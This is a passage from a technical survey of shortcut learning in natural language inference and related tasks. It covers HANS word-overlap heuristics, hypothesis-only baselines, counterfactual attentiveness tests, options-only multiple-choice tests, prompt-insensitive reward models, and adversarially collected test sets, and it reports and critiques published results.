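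Much of the 39% may not reflect syntactic skill, however. BERT scored only 77% on the matching template of entailed conjunctions ("The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" followed by "The secretaries saw the actors"), its lowest result on any entailment template. So it answered "non-entailment" on 23% of the valid conjunctions and 39% of the invalid ones, a difference of 16 points. Clauses under a conjunction such as "unless" or "because" give better evidence of a real distinction. BERT accepted all the valid cases ("Because the banker ran..." entails that the banker ran) and rejected half of the invalid ones ("Unless the senators ran..."). But it rejected none when the hypothesis was the clause outside the "unless".

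Because the heuristics are nested, the lexical overlap rule gives a wrong answer on every non-entailment item in HANS, including the subsequence and constituent items. Near-zero scores on all three parts could therefore come from one broad rule or several narrow ones. DA must be using the broad rule, because it has no access to word order. ESIM has access to word order, but its scores do not show whether it used that information.

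BERT did worse on subsequence items (4%) than on constituent items (16%), even though the constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence sentences may simply be harder, or that BERT learned the broad rule with an exception for some clauses. The MNLI counts are compatible with the second explanation. Of the 72 training pairs that contradict the subsequence rule, 58 also contradict the constituent rule, which leaves only 14 of the kind that the subsequence items test.

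### Overlap, or a default answer

Every word of every HANS hypothesis also appears in its premise, whichever label is correct, so the dataset has no items with low overlap. A model that answered "entailment" to any short, unfamiliar sentence about doctors and senators would get the same scores as one that relied on overlap. A control set could separate the two explanations by using the same nouns, verbs and templates but hypotheses that share few words with their premises.

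In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) provide something close to this control for ordinary sentences. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pre-training, on MNLI and tested them on SNLI, another large crowd-written NLI dataset. They grouped the SNLI pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise.

| Overlap | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
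|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

On these natural sentences, BERT answered "entailment" for 87% of the non-entailments with full overlap but only 17% of those with slightly less overlap, so it has no general preference for that answer. This supports the view that overlap matters outside the HANS templates. Rajaee and colleagues warn that crowd-written data contain noisy examples, especially in rare groups such as full-overlap non-entailments, so the 13.3% accuracy on that group may be somewhat too low.

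The table also suggests that "word overlap" is too loose a name for the cue. If models responded to the amount of overlap, accuracy on non-entailments should decline gradually as overlap rises. Instead it drops by 70 points at the last step, possibly because a hypothesis with 90% overlap contains a new word, and that word often makes it false. In one of the SNLI examples, the premise has two men in wheelchairs reaching for a basketball and the hypothesis has two women. A model could get such pairs right by reacting to the new word, and answer "entailment" whenever there is no new word. HANS cannot distinguish this rule from one based on the amount of overlap, because none of its hypotheses contains a new word.

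Rajaee and colleagues found what they call a reverse bias, a tendency to answer "non-entailment" when word overlap is low. On low-overlap pairs, BERT's accuracy is 55.5% for entailments and 96.7% for non-entailments. Some of this gap probably comes from difficulty, because entailments with few shared words depend on paraphrase ("youthful human beings" for "young people"). Three training methods that reduced errors on HANS left this bias roughly unchanged. None of the low-overlap scores is below chance, so a researcher looking only for below-chance scores would have missed the bias.

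Few-shot experiments in the same paper make the default-answer explanation harder to dismiss. Before any fine-tuning, BERT showed almost no preference on HANS, scoring 57.5% on entailments and 53.1% on non-entailments. After fine-tuning on small random samples of MNLI in the 32-example setting, it scored 98.3% on entailments and 3.3% on non-entailments. Even a sample of 100 MNLI pairs would contain fewer than one full-overlap pair on average, so BERT must have either extrapolated from a broader trend in the examples or learned a preference for "entailment" that had little to do with overlap.

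The researchers then balanced the samples so that each label was equally common at each of four levels of overlap, and overlap no longer predicted the label. BERT still mostly predicted "entailment". With the largest balanced samples, it scored 86.8% on the entailments and 15.8% on the non-entailments, although the second figure varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 16.5 points). The typical HANS pattern can therefore appear even when the training sample does not link overlap to the label. But these few-shot models got only about half of the ordinary MNLI items right, and fully trained models may behave differently.

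Changing the input format can even switch a model's constant answer from "entailment" to "non-entailment". Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, trained BERT on MNLI ten times and found that it answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS items. They then trained versions that received each sentence together with its Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph of who did what to whom. Accuracy on MNLI hardly changed (83% instead of 84%), but these models answered "non-entailment" on 86.6% of HANS items. Their overall accuracy on HANS was 47%, which implies roughly 84% on the non-entailments and 10% on the entailments. Anyone who looked only at the non-entailments would mistakenly conclude that the graphs had removed the reliance on overlap.

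Together, these results show that full word overlap influences BERT's answers to ordinary sentences. It is less certain how much of the near-zero score on HANS this influence explains, because none of these studies tested template sentences with low overlap.

### How a repair can teach the opposite shortcut

To test whether the retrained models had just memorised the 30 templates, McCoy and colleagues repeated the repair five times, each time withholding six templates from the training data and testing on those six. BERT's average accuracy on withheld templates was 56% for the 15 non-entailment templates, up from 12% before the repair, and 73% for the 15 entailment templates, down from about 97%. Some of what BERT learned carried over to new constructions, but the repair also made it more inclined to answer "non-entailment" in general.

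This can go wrong, as it did with passive sentences. One HANS template has invalid passives, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" followed by "The senators helped the managers". Another has valid ones, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" followed by "The tourists supported the authors". Before the repair, BERT accepted both kinds, so it scored 0% on the invalid passives and 100% on the valid ones. In one of the five experiments, the researchers withheld the valid passives and kept the invalid ones. BERT and the other three models then all scored 0% on the valid passives.

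The likely explanation is that all of the roughly 1,000 passive premises in the repair data were labelled "non-entailment". A model can fit them by comparing who did what in the two sentences, or by learning that a passive premise means "non-entailment". The second rule is simpler, and nothing in the added data contradicted it. The researchers had unintentionally planted a new cue, as others do deliberately by colouring images of digits, and that cue always gave the wrong answer on the withheld template.

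Something similar happened with "because" and "unless" when the researchers withheld both templates. The original BERT had partly distinguished them. After the repair, its accuracy rose from 50% to 100% on the "unless" sentences, which are non-entailments, but was 3% on the "because" sentences, which are entailments. It now labeled nearly every pair of that form a non-entailment, and a test of only the non-entailments would have missed this.

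### One hundred runs of the same training

The 2019 HANS paper reports scores for only one BERT model trained on MNLI in the standard way, without merged labels or added pairs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, always starting from the same pre-trained weights. The random seed changed only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. On ordinary MNLI items, the 100 models had nearly the same accuracy, between 83.6% and 84.8%. The next table gives their scores on parts of HANS where the correct answer is "non-entailment".

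| Non-entailment items | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – Subject-object swaps | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – Conjunctions | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| – Passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| All constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The first paper's 0% on subject-object swaps was thus unusually low by chance. Conjunctions were also easier than swaps on average, so the contrast between them was real, but its size depended on the random seed. A claim such as "BERT trained on MNLI cannot tell subject from object" is true of only some of these models. On passives, all 100 runs scored 4% or less, so that failure comes from the training method rather than the seed.

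How many runs fell below chance on the lexical overlap part also depends on the chance level used. A few runs reached at least 50%, the chance level for a coin toss, but every run was below 67%, the chance level for a three-way guess.

The paper's explanation is that many different solutions fit MNLI about equally well, just as three rules fitted the pictures of stars and moons, and small chance differences in training determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models that supports this. That work found two groups of models, one that was relatively successful on lexical overlap and one that behaved as if word order did not matter. The groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of low training error separated by regions of higher error.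 The spread in the models' scores therefore seems to reflect different kinds of solution, not just noise around a single one.

All 100 runs got the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary MNLI test items wrong, and some of these are non-entailments with high overlap. In one, a man keeps his word to his mare Whitebelly and borrows another horse, Gray Cloud. The hypothesis swaps the two names, and all 100 models missed the contradiction. Such errors suggest that overlap also causes BERT to make mistakes on sentences outside the HANS templates, though a few examples aren't enough to tell how often.

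### Whether the data or the model is at fault

A low score on a challenge set can mean that the training data lacked the right examples or that the model could not have learned from them. To distinguish these cases, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, take a model trained on the original dataset, fine-tune it on a small number of challenge examples, and test it on both datasets again. If it does well on both, the original data were probably too narrow. If neither score changes, the weakness is in the model. If accuracy on the original dataset falls, the two datasets conflict in some way, for example because the challenge set has a shortcut of its own.

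They applied this to five NLI challenge sets and one for reading comprehension, but not to HANS. One of the NLI sets adds "and true is true" to each hypothesis. It is called "word overlap", although the added words reduce the overlap. Training ESIM further on only 100 such examples closed more than 90% of the gap between its original and challenge scores, without reducing its accuracy on MNLI. Further training hardly helped on misspelled sentences.

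The same two models also closed the gap on a set about numerical reasoning, but their MNLI accuracy fell substantially. ESIM is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules correctly label more than 80% of that set. For instance, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those have the label "neutral". A quick recovery can therefore mean that the model learned a new shortcut, as with the passives in HANS.

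The HANS repair resembles inoculation with a very large amount of data. By Liu and colleagues' criteria, the results suggest that the original training data was the problem for BERT and ESIM. Both reached about 100% on HANS after the repair, while their MNLI accuracy rose slightly (from 84.1% to 84.4% for BERT and from 77.3% to 77.6% for ESIM). DA, however, still scored only 26% on the lexical overlap non-entailments, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. Because DA does not represent word order, it cannot distinguish "The doctor visited the lawyer" from the reverse, no matter how much data it is trained on.

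McCoy and colleagues also attribute the failure mainly to the training data. BERT had done well in earlier tests of subject-verb agreement, which require some ability to tell a subject from an object, yet it scored 0% on subject-object swaps after training on MNLI. They conclude that MNLI did not make clear how this information bears on entailment. They think the model also contributed, since SPINN learned from the same data as ESIM and did better on the subsequence and constituent items. The spread over 100 runs is consistent with both causes, since MNLI did not determine how BERT would use this information and BERT had no strong tendency toward one solution.

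Liu and colleagues note that the method needs a reasonably balanced mix of labels, because otherwise the model just learns to give the most common one. HANS as a whole meets this condition, but its non-entailment half, whose results researchers usually quote, has only one label.

### Scores on later models

The pattern did not disappear as soon as models got larger. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a comparison in which GPT-3 and RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on MNLI, performed similarly on HANS. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) tested a 530-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning. The model scored 51.6% with no examples in the prompt and 73.2% with several. The paper attributes the first score to the model's inherent biases. A model can therefore score near 50% on HANS without any training on MNLI, which is another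 reason not to treat such a score as proof of a learned overlap rule.

BERT's result has not changed. In *UNMASK* (2026), a study of how to find and remove shortcuts, BERT with ordinary fine-tuning scored 52.4% on HANS as a whole and 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap items, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

Two newer models do much better but still show the same imbalance. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. Both reached at least 92% on ordinary MNLI items. On HANS, Llama got 99.9% of the entailments and 39.2% of the non-entailments right, and Qwen got 99.2% and 45.1%. Although both score below 50% on non-entailments, they can evidently distinguish many of the pairs. The correlation between Llama's answers and the correct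 ones is about +0.49, compared with +0.18 for the original BERT. Almost all of the two models' errors are non-entailments that they labeled "entailment".

Interpreting a very high score requires checking the training data. In *C2PO*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) report 99.6% for a 14-billion-parameter model, but they had trained it on data that came partly from HANS. Their result therefore repeats the 2019 repair and doesn't test whether the model avoids the shortcut without training on such examples.

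Accuracy varies widely among models that receive the task only in a prompt. Gemma 3 1B, a small model, scored 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), with a few examples in the prompt. The paper does not divide the score by label, so Gemma's answers may have been random or all the same. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, scored 82% when Min and colleagues asked it to answer "yes" or "no" without any examples. Chance is 50% on both halves of HANS in this format, because there are only two answers rather than three labels to merge.

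Min and colleagues do not report GPT-4o's accuracy for each label, but we can partly infer the direction of its errors from another result. When they added the meaning graphs to the prompt, GPT-4o answered "no" on 1,759 more items and its accuracy rose to 87%. On 30,000 items, that is a gain of about 1,500 correct answers, so most of the additional "no" answers must have been right. At least a quarter of GPT-4o's original errors were therefore wrong "yes" answers, which the overlap heuristic predicts.

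## Hypothesis-only classifiers and the hard examples they define

Unlike HANS, a partial-input baseline does not require a guess about which shortcut models will learn. Researchers remove from every item a part that the task should require and check whether a model can still predict the labels. In NLI they usually remove the premise, because the hypothesis alone should not reveal the label, and then train and test a new model on only the hypotheses. If this hypothesis-only classifier beats chance, the hypotheses contain cues to the labels.

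### What the hypotheses give away

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, a simple classifier whose only inputs are which words and pairs of adjacent words occur. It classified 67.0% of SNLI examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, it scored 53.9% on genres seen in training and 52.3% on other genres, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

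The cues come from the way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a premise and had to write one sentence that is definitely true, one that might be true and one that is definitely false. For an entailment, a worker could quickly replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For a neutral sentence, they could add a detail or a purpose. For a contradiction, they could add a negation or say that the people are asleep, which rules out almost any activity in a photo caption. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. For a premise about two dogs running through a field, the sample answers were that there are animals outdoors (entailment) and that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral). Length is also a cue. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those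 with five or fewer are entailments. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, the classifier was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The table shows results for six of the ten datasets.

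| Dataset | Where the hypotheses come from | Hypothesis only | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI | Crowd workers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates about participants in an event | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Premise with a word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| ADD-1 | Premise with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | Premise with a pronoun replaced | 50.0% | 50.0% |

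The classifier scored 85.3% on ADD-1 by giving every item the most common label, so that score is not evidence of a leak. On SPR, the classifier outperformed the best published model that read both sentences (80.6%).

Poliak and colleagues looked for words that gave labels away by computing the share of each word's occurrences that went with each label. In SNLI, all 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 containing "sleeping", while 90% of those containing "instrument" were entailments. But single words explain only part of the results. FN+ has few such words, but it has many ungrammatical hypotheses, such as "That is the way the system creations", which are mostly non-entailments. The researchers checked 200 hypotheses by hand. Among the entailed hypotheses, 88% of those the classifier labeled "entailed" were grammatical, compared with 68% of the rest.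 Among the non-entailed hypotheses, 38% of those it labeled "entailed" were grammatical, compared with 20% of the rest. So the classifier's answers correlated with grammaticality even among hypotheses with the same correct label.

In SPR, the classifier seems to have used knowledge about the world. It correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". Answering this way ignores the premise but doesn't rely on a quirk of the dataset. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of methods for finding weaknesses in NLI data, notes that an above-chance score on partial input does not reveal which cue the classifier used.

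### The hard subset

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into an easy subset, which fastText classified correctly, and a hard subset, which it got wrong. FastText scores 0% on the hard subset by construction, so that subset is useful only for testing other models. The researchers trained three on both sentences: Decomposable Attention (DA) and ESIM, which later did so badly on HANS, and DIIN.

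| Model | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MNLI, easy | MNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, hypothesis only | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DA | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The models score 13 to 16 points lower on the hard examples than on the full test sets, but every score is still far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. So none of these models can be answering from the hypothesis alone the way fastText does.

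A model can rely partly on the hypothesis and still score above chance on the hard subset. Under the cue-following equations from the first section, with three equally common labels and $c = 0.9$, it could do so while taking its answer from the hypothesis on six items out of ten. By the same equations, DA's easy and hard scores on SNLI imply that it followed the hypothesis on 23% of the items and got 90% of the rest right.

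The 23% figure could be too high or too low. Mistaken or debatable labels would inflate it if they are more common in the hard subset, which is likely because arbitrary labels are hard to predict from the hypothesis. The figure would be too low if fastText often failed because a hypothesis had no strong cue, since a model that relies on cues loses little accuracy on those examples. It also leaves out any cue that fastText cannot represent.

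Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on artifacts, partly because most of the models' correct answers are on easy items. This is weak evidence, because easy items make up 67% of the SNLI test set. About 73% of DA's correct answers were on easy items, and a model that ignored the cues would have got nearly the same share.

Gururangan and colleagues advise against treating the hard subset as clean data and training on it alone. In the full dataset, for example, "no" is a strong sign of contradiction. If one removes the contradictions that contain it, most of the remaining sentences with "no" are neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a cue against contradiction.

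### From a leak in the data to a model's behaviour

A high hypothesis-only score shows that a model *could* get many items right without the premise. But the hypothesis-only classifier is a separate model trained without premises, and a model trained on both sentences might not use the same cues. Deleting the premise from the full model's input wouldn't settle whether it does, because that model wasn't trained on such input and may behave oddly on it.

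In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained two versions of RoBERTa on SNLI, one with hypotheses only (70% accuracy) and one with premises and hypotheses (91%). They selected test items that the hypothesis-only version or a bag-of-words model had answered correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts. They then rewrote each premise by hand so that a different label became correct, and left the hypothesis unchanged. In one item, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the edited premise, she sits on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which entails the same hypothesis.

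They made 50 items for each of the six possible label changes. A second annotator, who saw neither label, mostly agreed with the new labels (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.78). The table gives the full RoBERTa model's accuracy on the edited items.

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
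| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

RoBERTa's average accuracy is 73%. A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answers and got most of these items wrong, so RoBERTa clearly used the premise. The researchers describe accuracy as consistently above 70%, but when a neutral item became an entailment, the model got only 21 of 50 right. Random guessing among the three labels would do at least that well about one time in eight. The artifacts could explain this, because neutral hypotheses tend to contain extra details and RoBERTa may have kept treating them as a sign of "neutral". But entailment is also the strictest label, and an edited premise may support a detailed hypothesis less firmly than its author intended. Knowing which wrong labels RoBERTa chose would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper does not report them.

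The experiment also produced a real below-chance score, from a bag-of-words model that saw both sentences and got 16% of the edited items right. The model had answered many of the originals correctly, which was one of two ways an item could qualify for the test, and the edits made those answers wrong. The score shows that changing the premise had little effect on the model's answers, but not which words in the hypothesis it was using.

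The researchers built another 300 items from a two-answer task, in which an added sentence makes a hypothesis either more or less likely. After the edits, RoBERTa got about 75% of these right and the bag-of-words model got 24%. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are a warning sign that a model might be ignoring context, but cannot prove that it does. This conclusion seems right, and it is more careful than their title. They found that the model can override the artifacts in many cases, but it may still rely on them a good deal.

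Manual editing limits such a test to a few hundred items. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated it by replacing each premise with one randomly chosen from another item. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so they took the items that a model had labelled "entailment" or "contradiction" and measured the share whose label changed after the swap, which they call attentiveness. They applied the test to ten datasets in four tasks, adapting the "no relation" label to each task.

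The results depended strongly on the dataset. When given premises unrelated to the hypotheses, twelve language models fine-tuned on MNLI changed between 46.9% and 81.8% of their answers. Models trained on RTE, a smaller NLI dataset, changed 97% to 100%. The hypothesis-only baseline is also weaker on RTE, where it beats always guessing the most common label by 10.5 points, compared with up to 26 points on MNLI.

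Part of this contrast may come from the labels. RTE has only "entailment" and "non-entailment", so the test uses only items that the model called entailments. Elazar and colleagues warn that a model that relies on word overlap would pass easily, because random sentence pairs share few words. Their results on WANLI suggest that the number of labels is not the whole explanation. WANLI has three labels, like MNLI, but a leak of only 7.4 points, and no model trained on a dataset with a leak below 10 points had an attentiveness under 78.7%.

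Elazar and colleagues also argue that models don't have to become inattentive when partial inputs leak much of the answer. Their evidence comes from reading comprehension, where partial-input baselines beat always guessing the most common answer by 32 to 71 points, yet attentiveness was above 95%. I would not put much weight on this comparison.

A model that answers by copying words from the passage can rarely repeat its old answer after the swap, because the new passage usually lacks those words. If the test counts any changed answer as a success, such a model is almost guaranteed a high score.

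An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. A model might process the new premise and still label the pair a contradiction because the premise describes something else entirely. People would often do the same on SNLI, since readers of its captions tend to assume that "a man" in both sentences is the same man. "Neutral" was the right label for only 70% of the swapped SNLI pairs that the researchers inspected, so they dropped the dataset. The two studies therefore tested different data, and their conclusions conflict less than they appear to.

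GPT-3 was given the task only in a prompt, and its attentiveness on MNLI fell from 92.9% with no examples to 62.0% with nine, while its ordinary accuracy rose. Adding swapped pairs labeled "neutral" to the training data raised T5-large's attentiveness from 71.5% to 99.7% and left its accuracy at 89.3%. As with the HANS repair, this shows that the model could learn to handle such items. But it may have learned only that unrelated sentences are neutral, and still rely on the hypothesis when the sentences are related.

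### When the baseline finds nothing

When a partial-input baseline scores at chance, the dataset may still contain shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with two altered versions of SNLI. For the simpler one, they made three copies of every item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. Each hypothesis occurs equally often with all three labels, so no hypothesis-only classifier can beat chance, but a model that sees the premise can read the answer directly from it.

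A premise-only baseline would detect that trick, so in the other version they split the answer between the two sentences by adding one code word to the premise and one to the hypothesis. With code word A in the premise, for example, B in the hypothesis means entailment, D means neutral and F means contradiction. Other premise code words have different pairings. Neither code word predicts the label by itself, so both one-sentence baselines fail to find the pattern, although a model can solve the dataset without understanding any English.

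Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber looked for something similar in the real SNLI by giving a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items the original had got wrong. In one of these items, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying and the extra word is "camera". The correct label is "contradiction", and the most similar training items describe children smiling at cameras. The researchers consider this an artifact because the word looks useless to a person, but it could also be a reasonable guess, since people tend to smile for photographs. Either way, a hard subset is hard only relative to the classifier that defined it, and a classifier given one more word would have defined a different subset.

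### Answer options without the question

Researchers still train hypothesis-only classifiers. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), for example, builds one on the language model ELECTRA. With large language models, researchers can leave out part of the prompt instead of training a separate classifier.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested whether twelve models could answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone, and told them to use any strategy necessary. The test used 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and Super GPQA (graduate subjects). Every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Reasoning before answering significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36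 model-dataset pairs when the models could see the question, but in only 15 when they couldn't.

These scores mean something different from a hypothesis-only score. FastText learned only from the training hypotheses, so its success had to come from patterns in the dataset. A large language model can also use what it learned elsewhere, and it may be able to reconstruct the question. Balepur and colleagues read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces on ARC. Some traces used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Others recalled facts, ruled out options that were false regardless of the question, or guessed the missing question and answered it. Shallow cues were associated with wrong answers on ARC, but not on MMLU.

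When a model guessed the question in its trace on ARC, the guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if the final answer was right and 9% if it was wrong. Balepur and colleagues take this as a sign of real skill, but a model that first picks an option on a hunch and then makes up a question to fit it would also match the real question more often when the hunch is right. The traces passed three checks of whether they reflect the model's answers, but the researchers treat them only as soft evidence and can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) still describes it as unclear how models do so well from the options alone.

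In one case, editing the answer options gave firmer evidence. The question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, as the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model switched to the bottle as the new odd one out.

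These results don't show that the models ignore the question when they have it. On ARC and MMLU, they did much better with the question than without. On Super GPQA, GPT-5 Mini and two other models, answering without reasoning, scored about the same with or without the question. They may have ignored it, but they could also have got different items right in each condition. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of language models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong, repeats the older warning that a successful partial-input baseline shows only that a cue exists. The study tests whether models use the cue by moving it within the same record while leaving the error where it was.

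### Responses without the prompt

A reward model should score a response as an answer to a particular prompt. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested whether reward models for mathematics need the question. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, the reward model chose one, and the researchers measured how often the chosen solution was correct. They repeated this with the question deleted, and again with the question replaced by one from another problem. The table shows the results for two of their set-ups, averaged over four problem sets.

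| Input to the reward model | Qwen solutions, best of 16 | Llama solutions, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Correct question | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Question deleted | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Wrong question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

The reward models kept most of their benefit when the question was deleted. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models mainly judge whether a solution is internally consistent. That is plausible, since a worked solution usually repeats the numbers it needs and a reader can spot an algebra mistake without the question.

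Swapping in the wrong question had a much larger effect on the Llama solutions, where it eliminated the whole gain. A reward model that ignored the question would have made the same choices whichever question it saw, so the swap shows that this one uses the question when it has one. Deleting the question instead measures how much information the solution contains by itself, and the model can do without the question when none is given.

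The 24.0% accuracy with the reward model is slightly below the 24.8% without it, but this isn't evidence that the reward model preferred wrong solutions. The difference is small, and the proper chance level is the accuracy of a solution picked at random from the eight. The 24.8% may be higher than that chance level if it comes from the model's single most likely answer.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found a stronger dependence on the prompt when they compared scores *across* prompts. They averaged a reward model's scores for the responses to each prompt, and correlated these averages with average human ratings. With the real prompts, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 across models. When they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, the range fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Responses to the same original prompt still received similar scores, presumably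 because they share a topic and a style, but the scores no longer tracked human ratings. They acknowledge that the fixed instruction may also have disrupted the models' scoring because it was unusual.

The two results are compatible because they concern different comparisons. Xu and colleagues' reward models had to rank solutions to the same problem, which is also what reward models are usually trained to do. In the usual method, the model scores two responses to one prompt, and training widens the gap between the better response's score and the worse one's. If the better response is recognisable from its own features, the model can learn to prefer it without using the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) tries to counter this by splitting each score into a part that depends on the response alone and a part that also depends on the prompt, then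 using the response-only part to decide which training examples to prioritise. In its toy examples, the response-only part captured the reward model's bias towards features of the response.

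## Test sets and scoring rules that push scores below chance

FastText scored 0% on the hard subset of SNLI because that subset contained only examples it had misclassified. The same effect is harder to notice when people write the test items and keep the ones a model gets wrong. Scores can also fall below chance when a scoring rule gives credit only if several linked answers are all correct, or when cross-validation is used on a small balanced dataset. All of these can happen even if the model has not learned a shortcut.

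### Items kept because a model got them wrong

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers write NLI hypotheses to fool a live model. Each worker received a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label. If the model chose the target label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other workers then checked the labels of the hypotheses that fooled the model, and the test sets contain only those that passed.

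The target model in the first round (A1) was a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI. In the second and third rounds (A2 and A3), the target was a group of RoBERTa models trained with different random seeds, and the system picked one at random for each attempt. Bold figures in the table mark the targets. The three labels are balanced, so random guessing would get 33% right. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that the researchers converted to NLI.

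| Model and training data | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI, MNLI | **0.0%** | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| RoBERTa: the same plus FEVER and A1 | 68.7% | **19.3%** | 22.0% |
| RoBERTa: the same plus FEVER, A1 and A2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | **20.4%** |
| XLNet: all of these plus A3 | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |

The A1 test set keeps only hypotheses that BERT mislabeled during collection, so the same model scores 0% on it whatever caused the mistakes. BERT gave the intended label to about 70% of the hypotheses that workers wrote to fool it.

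The RoBERTa targets scored above zero because a hypothesis only had to fool the one model picked for that attempt, and the others in the group could still label it correctly. Nie and colleagues conclude from the below-chance scores that the workers had found weaknesses of the whole model class, and their collection figures support this. In the second round, the RoBERTa models gave the intended label on about 83% of attempts. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, the others would have labeled most of the kept items correctly, instead of about a fifth.

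*Beat the AI* (2020) measured how much of such a failure is specific to one trained copy of a model. The researchers wrote reading-comprehension questions that a target model answered wrongly, then retrained each target ten times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The three original targets scored 0% on the questions selected against them, by construction. The retrained copies averaged 10.7% for BiDAF (an older network), 19.7% for BERT and 15.7% for RoBERTa. None of these scores is below chance, which is close to zero in this task because a model has to pick out the exact answer from a passage. Even so, up to a fifth of the selected errors disappeared with a new random seed. Changing the model removed many more errors. RoBERTa, trained on the same ordinary questions as BiDAF, correctly answered 48.9% of the questions selected against BiDAF, and people correctly answered 62.6%.

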